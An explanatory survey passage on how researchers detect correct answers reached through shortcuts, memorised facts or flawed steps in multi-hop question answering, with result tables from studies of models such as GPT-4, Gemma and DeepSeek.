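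They also gave the model each question without the name to catch guesses based on wording. The Olympics example, for instance, would mention only "the person". If the model still answered correctly, they did not count that question for that model.

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models on 7,232 questions. A typical question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born. The researchers told the models to answer directly, discarded any reply that spelled out the intermediate fact (here, the birth year), and scored each model only on questions for which it knew both facts separately. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, answering only 8.4 percent correctly, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4o at 7.6 percent.

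GPT-4o's success varied widely with the type of bridge entity. It succeeded on 84.5 percent of questions with a country as the bridge and on 5.7 percent of those with a year. Only 166 of the questions have a country as the bridge, so the overall figure mostly reflects questions with a year. When GPT-4o could write out its steps, it answered 92.8 percent of the whole set correctly, so the low scores reflect its difficulty with reasoning without written steps.

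The average score was about three times as high on a similar set of questions without these precautions. Shortcuts probably explain much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. The precautions also remove famous pairs of names, and a model may be worse at combining facts about obscure people even when it can recall each fact separately. In addition, a model does not necessarily learn to associate two names that appear in the same document.

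### Tests on current models

Another way to rule out memory is to invent the facts. Yun and colleagues rewrote MuSiQue's supporting paragraphs so that every intermediate and final answer was fictional, then added a false chain that branches off at each hop. Without the documents, none of the models they tested this way answered any question correctly. With only the original supporting paragraphs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an exact match of 59.1 percent. This fell to 50.9 with fictional facts and to 47.7 when the false chains were added. The paper also reports 44.3 for the same model on the finished dataset, which would mean the false chains lowered the score by 6.6 points rather than 3.2. On either figure, the switch to fictional facts lowered it more. Some of that drop may come from flaws in the rewritten text, but it suggests that familiar facts had been helping the model even when it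 was given all the evidence.

Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, measured this dependence directly in three models from 2026: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. They took the questions that a model answered correctly with all the documents and removed the evidence for one hop at a time. The "behavioral necessity rate" (BNR) is the average share of these removals that made the answer wrong. If *N* is the number of questions the model first answered correctly, *kᵢ* the number of pieces of evidence for question *i*, and *wᵢ* the number of removals that led to a wrong answer, then

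BNR = (1/*N*) · Σ *wᵢ* / *kᵢ*.

As a control, they removed a similar amount of irrelevant text. The table gives averages for the three models, in percent. The last row uses Bhuiya and colleagues' questions with false paths.

| Questions | BNR | Correct with all documents | Correct with irrelevant text removed | Correct with evidence for one hop removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
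| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| Plausible distractors | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

The HotpotQA figure of 16.6 percent is too low for word matching to explain. A model that used the shortcut in the Schmeichel question could still answer without the sentence about his father, but not without the sentence about the IFFHS vote. It would fail after one of the two removals, giving a BNR of 50 percent. The models must therefore often have found the answer even after the sentence that states it was removed. They probably remembered many of these answers. In other cases, the remaining text may have repeated the fact, or the models may have guessed between the two options in a comparison question.

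Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions with invented names and complete false paths. The BNR rose from 27.4 to 94.4 percent, while the models still answered between 68.5 and 83.5 percent of the questions correctly. In a smaller trial with 73 questions, invented names and rewritten evidence raised the BNR from 23 to 58 percent, and adding false paths raised it to 91 percent. The increase to 58 percent is good evidence that the models had been using memory to make up for missing documents. The increase to 91 percent is harder to interpret because, once the true evidence is gone, a model may follow the complete false path whether or not it had relied on the true evidence before.

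In the same trial, current models were much better than earlier ones at rejecting false paths. Six earlier models averaged 65.5 percent on the original questions and 19.5 percent on the rebuilt ones, and GPT-4o fell from 71.2 to 16.4 percent. The three current models fell only from 94.9 to 82.8 percent. Models still have difficulty with long documents. On 216 rebuilt questions with prompts of up to 575,000 tokens (words or parts of words), 16 models scored from 26.1 percent (Kimi K2.6) to 82.6 percent (Claude Opus 5).

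The main difficulty has changed since 2019. Misleading words no longer cause errors very often in large language models, and false paths cause many fewer errors in the newest models than in GPT-3.5. But current models have memorized so many facts from Wikipedia that they may still be able to use a fact after the document stating it is removed from a standard dataset.

### Why the averages do not identify individual shortcuts

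Tests that withhold evidence can show how far a model's correct answers depend on that evidence across a set of questions, but not which of those answers came from shortcuts. Suppose a model answers "pound sterling" to the Billy Giles question both before and after a tester removes the paragraph that places Belfast in Northern Ireland. It may have jumped straight from Belfast to the currency. It may have remembered where Belfast is and taken every hop. Or it may have used the paragraph at first and relied on memory only once the paragraph was removed. The model would give the same two answers in all three cases, but only the first involves a shortcut. Tao and colleagues likewise caution that their measure doesn't reveal whether a model used a hop internally.

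A wrong answer after the removal is also ambiguous, because the model may have needed the paragraph or may have been guessing both times. Running each version of the question several times would help identify lucky guesses, but Tao and colleagues mostly ran each version once. Even many runs could not distinguish between the three explanations for an answer that stays correct without the paragraph.

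A model that depends on the evidence can still get a step wrong. It may need the paragraph about Giles's death to answer at all, yet misread "Belfast" as "Glasgow" and give the correct answer, the pound. Removing the paragraph would prevent it from answering, just as it would for a model that had read the paragraph correctly. To tell the two apart, a tester has to ask the model where Giles died.

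## Tests that ask the sub-questions separately

The simplest way to check individual hops is to ask a model the full question, ask it each sub-question separately, and compare the answers. For the Schmeichel question, the sub-questions are who Kasper Schmeichel's father is and what the IFFHS voted Peter Schmeichel in 1992. The tester usually writes the correct bridge entity into the second sub-question so a mistake on the first doesn't carry over.

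Each of the three answers can be right or wrong, which gives eight outcomes.

| Full question | First sub-question | Second sub-question | What the outcome suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | The model can take both hops and may have done so |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The model may have bypassed the first hop |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The second sub-question may be badly worded, or the full answer was a guess |
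| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The model guessed, remembered the answer, or misread both sub-questions |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The model has both facts but did not combine them |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The error probably began at the first hop |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The error probably began at the second hop |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model can take neither hop |

The second row is the pattern to expect from the word-matching shortcut in the Schmeichel question, which never requires the father's name.

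### Early results on HotpotQA

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, put sub-questions separately to DFGN, DecompRC and CogQA, three leading HotpotQA systems from 2019. A program split each bridge question into two sub-questions. People then corrected the sub-questions and discarded any original question that didn't need two hops, which left 1,000 questions. The test results are now mainly of historical interest because these systems were small, specialized networks.

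One question asks what year Guns N' Roses promoted a movie starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. The system correctly answered 1999. When asked separately which movie this was, it answered *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. It may have found the year by looking for the band's name.

Scored by exact match, CogQA got at least one sub-question wrong in 49.8 percent of the cases where its final answer was correct, compared with 50.4 percent for DecompRC and 60.4 percent for DFGN. Some of these sub-question answers differed from the expected ones only in form, such as "1986 to 2013" instead of "from 1986 to 2013". Accepting close matches lowered the range to 38 to 49 percent.

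Even the looser figures probably overstate the number of shortcuts. In 22 to 25 percent of correct answers, the model failed only the first sub-question. In many other cases it failed the second, which skipping the first hop doesn't explain. DFGN's F1 fell from 72 on the full questions to 61 on the second sub-questions, although these ask for the same answer and supply the bridge entity. This is probably because DFGN had learned from long questions and handled short ones badly. The same problem could have caused some of the failures on the first sub-question.

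### Altered facts in CofCA

In *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave the same kind of test to large language models and altered the facts so that memory would not help. A language model replaced names, dates and other key words in 300 Wikipedia passages, then translated the text into Chinese and back to change the phrasing. For example, a passage about Radio City, India's first private FM station, launched on 3 July 2001, became one about Permission, Africa's second public FM station, launched on 4 August 2002. Language models then wrote questions and sub-questions about the new passages, and people checked them.

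GPT-4 had an exact-match score of 69.9 percent on HotpotQA and 53.1 percent on the two-hop questions about altered passages. Memory probably accounts for only part of this gap, because the two sets also contain different questions. When Wu and colleagues altered passages from HotpotQA itself, GPT-4's score fell from 71.4 to 63.5 percent.

Like Tang and colleagues, they also published the share of two-hop questions with each of the eight outcomes. The table below uses both sets of exact-match results to show how often sub-questions failed, in percent. O1-preview is a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering.

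| System | Any sub-question failed, full answer right | First sub-question failed, full answer right | First sub-question failed, full answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 60.4 | 43.7 | 47.7 |
| DecompRC | 50.4 | 39.0 | 41.5 |
| CogQA | 49.8 | 38.9 | 44.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.1 | 35.5 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4 | 18.1 | 13.5 | 32.4 |
| O1-preview | 16.5 | 10.5 | 45.1 |

The last two columns are more informative than the first. If a model needs the first hop to answer the full question, it should fail the first sub-question much more often when its full answer is wrong than when it is right. O1-preview showed this pattern, but the 2019 systems failed the first sub-question almost as often when their full answers were right. Those systems may have skipped the first hop, or odd wording may have made their sub-question results too noisy to show a connection. The two studies also used different questions,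 so better models may not explain the whole change.

Exact match inflates the failure rates here too. When asked for the launch date of Africa's second public FM station, GPT-4 answered "4 August 2002". The reference was "2002", so exact match counted a correct and more precise answer as a failure. Wu and colleagues also looked at 20 correct final answers from GPT-4 and found that about four had wrong sub-answers. That is close to the 18 percent in the table, though 20 answers are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

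### Documents in different languages

In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) tested whether models can link facts from documents in different languages. For the Corliss Archer question, an English document might identify the actress as Shirley Temple, and a French one might give her government position, chief of protocol.

The researchers combined the questions from Tang and colleagues with MuSiQue and removed any question that the tested models could answer with a document missing. They then used GPT-4o-mini to translate the rest into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. They ran the sub-question test on Google's Gemma-3-27B, using the HotpotQA questions. The table gives the percentage of correct full answers for which the model got only the first sub-question wrong.

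| Language of the question | Both documents in the same language | At least one document in another language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7 | 12 |
| French | 19 | 23 |
| Russian | 12 | 15 |
| Arabic | 10 | 25 |
| Chinese | 16 | 33 |

Meng and colleagues call these cases "unfaithful", but they also found evidence that the model had used the first document. They removed parts of the text and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The first document accounted for at least a third of the two documents' combined effect. In most of the language combinations they tested, its share was higher when the model had failed the first sub-question than when it had answered everything correctly.

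The filter supports the same conclusion, because the remaining questions had been unanswerable in English without the first document. Gemma therefore probably used something in that document even when it could not name the bridge entity on request, but it is less clear what it used. Removing a sentence about *Kiss and Tell* might lower the probability of "chief of protocol" because the model had identified Shirley Temple, or only because the sentence shared words with the question.

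Gemma also failed in the opposite way, answering both sub-questions correctly but the full question wrong. When all the text was in one language, this happened in 3 to 18 percent of the cases where its full answer was wrong. Meng and colleagues then gave it the sub-questions in order, followed by its own answers and the full question. Its average F1 on these cases rose from 7.2 to 39.8. This is still lower than expected, because the second sub-answer is normally also the final answer and the model could have copied it. Some of the remaining errors may therefore come from the scoring or from answers in the wrong language.

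### Disagreement as a warning sign

If a direct answer and a step-by-step answer conflict, at least one is wrong, and a tester can see the conflict without knowing the correct answer. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, studied how well this works as a warning. They gave nine models 1,433 questions from six datasets, without documents, and prompted each model in three ways:

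- Direct: the model receives only the full question.
- Assistive: the model receives all the sub-questions together and answers them in one response.
- Incremental: the model receives one sub-question at a time, filled in with its earlier answers, and never sees the full question while answering them. Other researchers use similar isolation to make written reasoning more faithful.

People checked every set of sub-questions, so a bad split should rarely be the reason for a conflict.

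Splitting the question helped the weaker models most. On MuSiQue, Llama-3.3-70B rose from 24.5 percent with direct prompting to 34.0 percent with assistive prompting, while GPT-5.1 rose only from 53.9 to 54.3 percent. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models have internalized the necessary steps. GPT-5.1 also had its built-in reasoning switched on for the direct prompt, so it may have split the question without being told to. Incremental prompting lowered its score to 46.1 percent, perhaps because a sub-question is harder to interpret without the full question around it.

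Disagreement between the direct and assistive answers was still a useful sign of error for GPT-5.1. On MuSiQue, 46 percent of the model's direct answers were wrong, compared with 75 percent of those that conflicted with the assistive answer. Disagreement flagged 59 percent of the wrong answers and missed the rest because the model made the same mistake both ways. Across the six datasets, disagreement predicted errors with a ROC-AUC of 0.65 to 0.81, which was higher on four of them than asking the model whether it was sure.

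However, the advantage may not come from the sub-questions. The researchers also asked models the full question seven times and counted how many answers agreed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one of the three strongest models included in this comparison. For that model, counting agreement gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.76 on three datasets, compared with 0.73 for disagreement between direct and assistive answers. For the three weaker models in the comparison, disagreement between direct and assistive answers worked better.

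Madhwal and colleagues also sorted the conflicts by which answer was right. For GPT-5.1, they report that both answers were wrong in 67.1 percent of cases, only the assistive answer was right in 15.3 percent, and only the direct answer was right in 17.6 percent. The last figure is probably too low, because the breakdown seems to include questions on which both prompts produced the same wrong answer. On MuSiQue, for example, the figure is 18.2 percent, but a quarter of the conflicting direct answers were right.

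The cases where only the direct answer was right matter most for finding shortcuts. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the model may have reached these answers by a shortcut, since it could not reproduce them step by step.

### False alarms

One of their examples shows why a failed sub-question is weak evidence of a shortcut. The question was which building is the tallest in the state where Yosemite National Park is located. When prompted directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the reference answer, the Wilshire Grand Center in Los Angeles. When prompted step by step, it correctly placed Yosemite in California but then named the Salesforce Tower in San Francisco as the tallest building.

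The paper presents this as a failure to recover the intermediate facts, but the model did recover the only intermediate fact, California. It failed the last sub-question, which it has to answer whatever route it takes. The word "tallest" is also ambiguous, because the Wilshire Grand Center is taller if its spire counts, but the Salesforce Tower has the higher roof. The model may have taken both hops each time and interpreted "tallest" differently.

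Another example is more consistent with a shortcut. The same model correctly answered 5 August 1948 when asked for the birth date of the cover artist of *The Savage Frontier*, Larry Elmore, but named Keith Parkinson when asked who the artist was. It may have linked the title directly to the date, or it may have recalled Elmore for the full question and Parkinson for the shorter one. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) tests for this kind of inconsistency by asking for the same fact alone and as part of a longer query.

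Asking each sub-question several times would help separate unstable recall from a consistent gap. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, did this with Llama-3.1-70B on MuSiQue, taking ten answers to each sub-question for every earlier answer it might depend on. They then added up the probabilities of all the routes to a final answer. For the Billy Giles question, leaving out the middle hop, the calculation is

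*P*(pound) = *P*(Belfast) · *P*(pound | Belfast) + *P*(Glasgow) · *P*(pound | Glasgow).

Suppose the model gives Giles's place of death as Belfast six times and Glasgow four times, but always gives the pound as the currency. Its confidence in the pound is then 100 percent. The uncertainty shows up only in the answers to the sub-question, so a tester looking for spurious correct answers has to examine confidence in those answers separately. In the experiment, confidence in the intermediate answers identified the wrong ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.744, which is useful but far from reliable.

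Repetition doesn't help if the tester has chosen the wrong sub-questions. Liu and colleagues point out that some questions have several valid decompositions, so a model can fail a reference sub-question that its own decomposition didn't require. A model that depends on a search tool may also fail because the search missed the fact, and *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) checks whether the retrieved passages contain it.

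### False reassurance

Tang and colleagues hoped their test could help ensure that models with three correct answers "actually go through the reasoning steps". But a correct sub-answer shows only that the model can take that step when asked.

A question in *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) is which political party was founded in the country of *Candida*'s author *n* years before 1968, where *n* is the number of three-member committees that seven people can form. The author is Bernard Shaw, the country is Ireland, and *n* is 35, so the answer is Fine Gael, founded in 1933. The multiple-choice options are Fine Gael, the Labour Party, Fianna Fáil and Sinn Féin, which are all Irish parties, and only Fine Gael dates from 1933. A model can therefore work out the year and choose the right party without knowing who wrote *Candida*. If a tester then asks about the author and his country separately,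 the model may answer both questions correctly, and the test will not detect that it skipped those two hops when it answered the full question.

A model can also pass by guessing. Without written reasoning, the models that Gu and colleagues tested chose the right option on only about 60 percent of the questions for which they had answered every sub-question correctly. With four options, random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. If the models combined the facts on 47 percent of these questions and guessed on the rest, they would score about 60 percent, with about 13 points coming from lucky guesses.

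Evidence from models' internal activity supports the same conclusion. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how language models reason, describes an experiment that looked for the bridge entity in that activity. Researchers found it when the model combined the facts, but not when the question invited a shortcut. A separate sub-question can't reveal this difference because it prompts the model to produce the bridge entity whether or not the model used it before. To learn how the model produced its original answer, a tester has to examine that answer and any reasoning the model wrote to reach it.

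## Studies that check the written reasoning behind correct answers

Several groups have counted spurious correct answers by checking the models' written steps. Their results range from about 1 percent of correct answers to more than two-thirds, largely because they counted different things.

### GPT-4 answering from memory

In *Analysis of LLM’s “Spurious” Correct Answers*, Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 multi-hop questions without any documents and had it write evidence triples and then an answer. They used random samples of 100 questions each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, plus 120 from JEMHopQA, a Japanese dataset.

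The researchers judged the triples by hand and accepted ones that differed from the reference if they were correct and sufficient to answer the question. For example, GPT-4 could write that the band Modest Mouse formed in "Issaquah, Washington", where the reference used separate triples for the town and the state. The table gives percentages of all questions, except in the last column. Some rows do not add up to 100 because a few answers had formatting errors.

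| Dataset | Answer and evidence right | Only answer right | Only evidence right | Both wrong | Spurious share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 50.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 41.0 | 8/58 = 13.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 39.0 | 18.0 | 0.0 | 43.0 | 18/57 = 31.6 |
| JEMHopQA | 47.5 | 15.8 | 0.8 | 34.1 | 15.8/63.3 = 25.0 |

The paper's headline figure of 31 percent is the share of correct answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA that were spurious. Spurious answers made up 18 percent of all answers on that dataset. The samples are also small. With 18 spurious answers out of 57 correct ones, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 45 percent. The HotpotQA rate is even less certain, because a breakdown by question type lists six spurious answers instead of eight, which would make the rate about 11 percent.

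Wrong answers almost always came with wrong evidence. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a verifier that rejected every answer with a wrong triple would have caught all 43 wrong answers, but it would also have rejected 18 correct ones. Rejecting those 18 would be a serious mistake if the goal were only to get correct answers, but a test of reasoning should find them.

Writing triples may also have changed the answers. GPT-4's exact-match score on 2WikiMultiHopQA was 24 percent with only the question, 34 percent with five example questions and answers added, and 48 percent when the examples also included triples. The rates in the table may therefore not apply to answers that GPT-4 gives without writing its evidence first.

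### How a false date can leave the answer right

One question asks who was born first, Ivan Foster or Ian Paisley. The reference triples are (Ivan Foster, born in, 1943) and (Ian Paisley, born in, 1926). GPT-4 gave the right year for Paisley but wrote 1934 for Foster. Since 1934 is still later than 1926, GPT-4 correctly answered "Ian Paisley".

The answer depends only on the order of the dates. If the model gets Foster's birth year wrong by *e* years and Paisley's right, its answer is still correct as long as

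1943 + *e* > 1926, or *e* > −17.

GPT-4's error was −9. The answer would have been the same if GPT-4 had made Foster up to 16 years too old, or any number of years too young.

To study this further, Ishii and colleagues took 30 questions from each of four datasets, choosing ones that compare numbers or dates. The fourth dataset was DROP, an English dataset of questions that require arithmetic. The table counts questions and leaves out one HotpotQA answer with a formatting error. No answer was wrong when the evidence was right.

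| Dataset | Answer and evidence right | Only answer right | Both wrong | Spurious share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 22 | 5 | 2 | 19% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 12 | 14 | 4 | 54% |
| JEMHopQA | 15 | 11 | 4 | 42% |
| DROP | 14 | 11 | 5 | 44% |

The paper reports that 36 to 46 percent of answers were spurious on three of the datasets, but those are shares of all 30 questions. Among correct answers, 42 to 54 percent were spurious. These figures are very imprecise. For 2WikiMultiHopQA, the true share could be anywhere from about 35 to 71 percent.

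This is partly because these questions usually offer only two options, so a model with useless evidence would still be right about half the time. But across the four samples, GPT-4 was right in 41 of the 56 cases with wrong evidence (73 percent), so its wrong dates and values were probably often close enough to the true ones to keep them in the right order.

A model can also name the wrong bridge entity and still answer correctly. Another question was whether *Aardram* or *Land and Freedom* has the older director. GPT-4 named the wrong director for *Aardram*, but that man was born in 1956, the same year as the real one. Ken Loach, who directed *Land and Freedom*, was born in 1936, so GPT-4's answer was still correct. In the 2WikiMultiHopQA sample, 10 of GPT-4's 14 correct answers to questions of this type were spurious.

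A model can make even larger errors on yes-or-no questions and still answer correctly. When asked whether Ai Yazawa wrote two particular manga, GPT-4 named the wrong author for one of them. The correct answer was "no", and any author other than Yazawa would have led to it.

### Why most of these are lucky errors

In the Foster and *Aardram* examples, GPT-4 stated every fact the question called for but got one wrong. Like placing Billy Giles's death in Glasgow, these errors happened not to change the final answer, and there is no sign that the model skipped a hop. In the paper's breakdown, 37 of 43 spurious answers came from questions that compare two things.

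The other six came from questions in which one fact leads to the next, and even in some of these, an error happened to lead to the right answer. When asked where Prince Ernest Gottlieb's father was born, GPT-4 named the wrong father, Leopold instead of Augustus, but still gave the right birthplace because both men, who came from the same family, were born in Dessau.

Two other examples look more like skipped hops. In one, GPT-4 had to say after which war the facility where Hideki Tojo died was established. It named a hospital that doesn't exist, then correctly answered "World War II". In the other, it had to say in which country a British actor from a 1946 musical comedy lived as an adult. Its triples named neither the film nor the actor, but it correctly answered "the United States". Ishii and colleagues suggest that the model had learned such answers in advance.

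If GPT-4 used the triples it wrote, skipped hops therefore explain at most six of the 43 spurious answers. But it may have guessed some comparisons first and added dates afterwards, and checking the dates can't reveal whether it did.

Comparing the triples with a database would expose the false dates only if the database contains the correct dates. Wikidata could correct every false triple in the 2WikiMultiHopQA sample, because the dataset's questions came from Wikidata. Wikidata had complete evidence for fewer than a third of the questions in the HotpotQA and JEMHopQA samples.

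### Checks against a database and against documents

Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, automated a check of this kind using Freebase, a database of about 126 million triples. They tested six models, from Mistral 7B to ChatGPT, on two datasets, ComplexWebQuestions and GrailQA. A program matched each written step to the most similar triple in Freebase and counted the step as false if the match was too weak. The reasoning passed if the matched triples formed an unbroken path from the question to the correct answer.

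On average, the models scored 15.8 points higher for answers than for reasoning on ComplexWebQuestions, and 16.4 points higher on GrailQA. ChatGPT scored 49.9 for answers and 37.1 for reasoning on ComplexWebQuestions, and 23.7 and 4.2 on GrailQA. Dividing the gap between ChatGPT's two scores by its answer score gives a rough estimate of the share of its correct answers that lack a valid reasoning path, which is 26 percent on ComplexWebQuestions and 82 percent on GrailQA.

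The second figure is probably too high, because the program rejects a true step if Freebase lacks the fact or has it in very different words. When two experts reviewed 100 of ChatGPT's responses on ComplexWebQuestions, they accepted about 14 percent of the reasoning that the program had rejected. The review didn't cover GrailQA.

Nguyen and colleagues report that the gap grows with model size, and suggest that larger models may be able to answer more questions without reasoning. But a gap measured in points tends to grow whenever a model answers more questions correctly. By the same rough division, 87 percent of Mistral 7B's correct answers on GrailQA lacked a valid path, slightly more than for ChatGPT.

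Models make fewer such errors when they can read the documents. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) had people compare six models' 1,080 answers to questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue with the intended reasoning paths. Almost all the correct answers came from reasoning with the intended number of hops and no mistakes.

The models that Yadav and colleagues tested differed most from GPT-4 on questions like the one about the two directors, where they made every hop correctly on 94 to 100 percent of questions. Even models with 7 and 8 billion parameters did well, so access to the documents probably explains most of the difference.

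The results for MuSiQue are less clear. The larger models took exactly the intended hops on only 45 to 65 percent of questions but still answered many of the others correctly, especially DeepSeek-R1. However, reasoning also didn't count as "fully correct" if the model completed the intended hops and then consulted an unnecessary document. The difference between the rates of correct answers and fully correct reasoning therefore doesn't show how many correct answers had a false step.

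Yadav and colleagues cite Ishii and colleagues as evidence that models exploit shortcuts, although most of GPT-4's errors were false facts. Yadav and colleagues' annotators had trouble telling shortcuts from flawed logic. An early version of their annotation scheme had a separate category for correct answers reached with too few hops, none of them false. The final version groups these answers with wrong answers that came from incomplete reasoning.

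### Arithmetic with every step specified

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the whole procedure, which avoids the question of what the model knows. Each prompt supplies two numbers and defines later values from earlier ones, such as *S*₃ = *S*₁ + *S*₂ and *S*₄ = *S*₃ − *S*₂, for 5 to 95 steps. A program then recalculates each step from the values the model wrote, so an early mistake doesn't cause every later step to be marked wrong.

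Ten of the 15 models showed their steps in at least half of their outputs. Seven of these gave a correct final answer with at least one wrong or missing step on 12 to 20 percent of all examples. The paper reports the share of correct answers with every step right, which implies that 29 to 41 percent of these models' correct answers had a wrong or missing step.

Many of the flaws may not have mattered. One published procedure includes the step *S*₆ = *S*₄ − *S*₂, but the final result is *S*₇ = *S*₂ + *S*₅, so an error in *S*₆ would not change the answer. The program was also strict about rounding. For Magistral, a model with 24 billion parameters, the average share of steps before the first error rose from 52 to 85 percent when the permitted deviation increased from 0.1 to 1 percent. The program counted missing steps as flaws too, so the totals combine skipped steps with false ones.

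Two much larger models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5, gave a correct answer despite a flawed step in only about 2 percent of examples. Panda and colleagues had saved only some of these models' outputs, but easier examples don't explain the low rate. On the types of procedure with saved outputs from every model, DeepSeek-V3.2 got all steps right 99 percent of the time and Kimi-K2.5 97.5 percent, compared with 52.5 percent for Magistral.

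### Small models and an averaged score

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports the highest rates of flawed reasoning behind correct answers. The study tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on HotpotQA, math problems and science questions. Each model's average rate across the three tasks was between 50 and 69 percent. Individual results ranged from 44 percent for Mistral on math to 84 percent for Qwen on HotpotQA.

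Advani gives the example of a model that works out 15 percent of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2, and then writes that the result is 12. The answer is correct, but the multiplier should be 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16.

To measure such flaws, three language models scored each step as 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. Advani averaged the step scores and counted the reasoning as flawed if the average was below 0.8. For *k* steps, of which *w* are wrong and *h* partly flawed, the average is

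1 − (*w* + *h*/2)/*k*,

so the reasoning counts as flawed only if *w* + *h*/2 is greater than *k*/5. One wrong step gives a three-step explanation an average of 0.67, which fails. The same error in a six-step explanation gives 0.83, which passes. A ten-step explanation can pass with two wrong steps, but a two-step explanation fails if a single step is only partly flawed. The result therefore isn't the share of correct answers with a wrong step, and it depends on how finely a model divides its reasoning.

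The averaging also complicates Advani's explanation that Qwen's rate is high because longer reasoning offers more chances for error. Longer reasoning may contain more errors, but each one has less effect on the average.

The quality of the step scores is also uncertain. In a check on 500 steps, the three judges' agreement was 0.657, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges often agreed, but they could all have made the same mistakes.

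Advani also tried to improve the models' reasoning and measured the effect in standard deviations of the reasoning score. Supplying the correct reference passages raised scores on HotpotQA by 0.51 to 0.93, which fits the evidence that many false steps come from faulty memory. When models had to critique and correct their own reasoning, their scores fell by 0.14 on average and by as much as 0.33. Telling them to verify each step before moving on lowered scores by about the same amount on average.

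Advani argues that small models told to critique their reasoning don't really examine it, but produce text that looks like reflection and introduces new errors. The evidence for this explanation is weak. With self-critique, calculation errors fell from 60 to 56 percent of all flawed steps, while made-up facts rose from 25 to 27 percent and logical leaps from 14 to 17 percent. Because these are shares of a total, a fall in one raises the combined share of the others, even if the models made up no more facts than before. Advani also cautions that larger models may respond differently to self-critique.

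### Recent frontier models

Several 2026 studies examined models that were at or near the frontier when tested, although none used the standard multi-hop datasets. The closest is *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which covers agents that search the web and combine what they find. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each attempted 465 tasks with two sets of agent software. Language models suggested possible errors in the records of these runs, and human experts checked them.

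The experts found errors in 36.9 percent of the runs that ended in a correct answer. Wang and colleagues counted a judgment as an error if it affected the route to the answer and was mistaken, unsupported or premature. This definition includes correct guesses that the agent treated as established without evidence, but excludes false beliefs that the agent later corrected.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) looked for any false step, whether or not it affected the answer. They collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Of 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (16 percent) contained at least one false step.

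Most of these errors had little to do with the answer. Eight occurred while the model was exploring an idea or were later corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation errors too small to change the conclusion. Only two, in 1.3 percent of correct answers, were in the argument that supported the answer. One of these was on a question about whether a violin's resonance frequency rises or falls when a mute is added to the bridge. The model correctly answered that it falls, but its argument was about amplitude.

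These counts are uncertain because errors in advanced physics are hard to identify. Physicists and language models reviewed the solutions separately and agreed only 79 percent of the time on whether a solution contained an error. For 16 of the 24 flawed solutions, the lead author had to settle the label.

Errors that don't affect the answer also appear to be common in mathematics. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) used language models to trace which steps DeepSeek-R1 used to reach its answers to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. It found that about 89 percent of DeepSeek-R1's errors played no part in deriving the final answer.

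A model can also skip the required reasoning without writing anything false. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem in which the model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model estimated the primes' size, tested nearby numbers and found the right six. Its calculations were correct, but it used a numerical search instead of the intended number theory.

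An automatic judge classified between 8 and 44 percent of each frontier model's correct answers as shortcuts of this kind, including 21 percent for GPT-5.5 and 11 percent for Kimi-K3. Ren and colleagues call these rates lower bounds because the judge found only 61 percent of the shortcuts that human experts identified in a sample of 300 solutions. However, the published figures imply that it also flagged about 17 percent of the solutions the experts considered sound. False alarms may be rarer outside this sample, which deliberately included many suspicious solutions, but they could still account for much of the measured rate for models that seldom take shortcuts.

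### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

The studies' rates are hard to compare because the studies divide by different totals. Ishii and colleagues found that 18 of 100 answers to questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA were correct but had wrong evidence. Those 18 are 18 percent of all answers, 32 percent of the 57 correct answers, and 30 percent of the 61 answers with wrong evidence.

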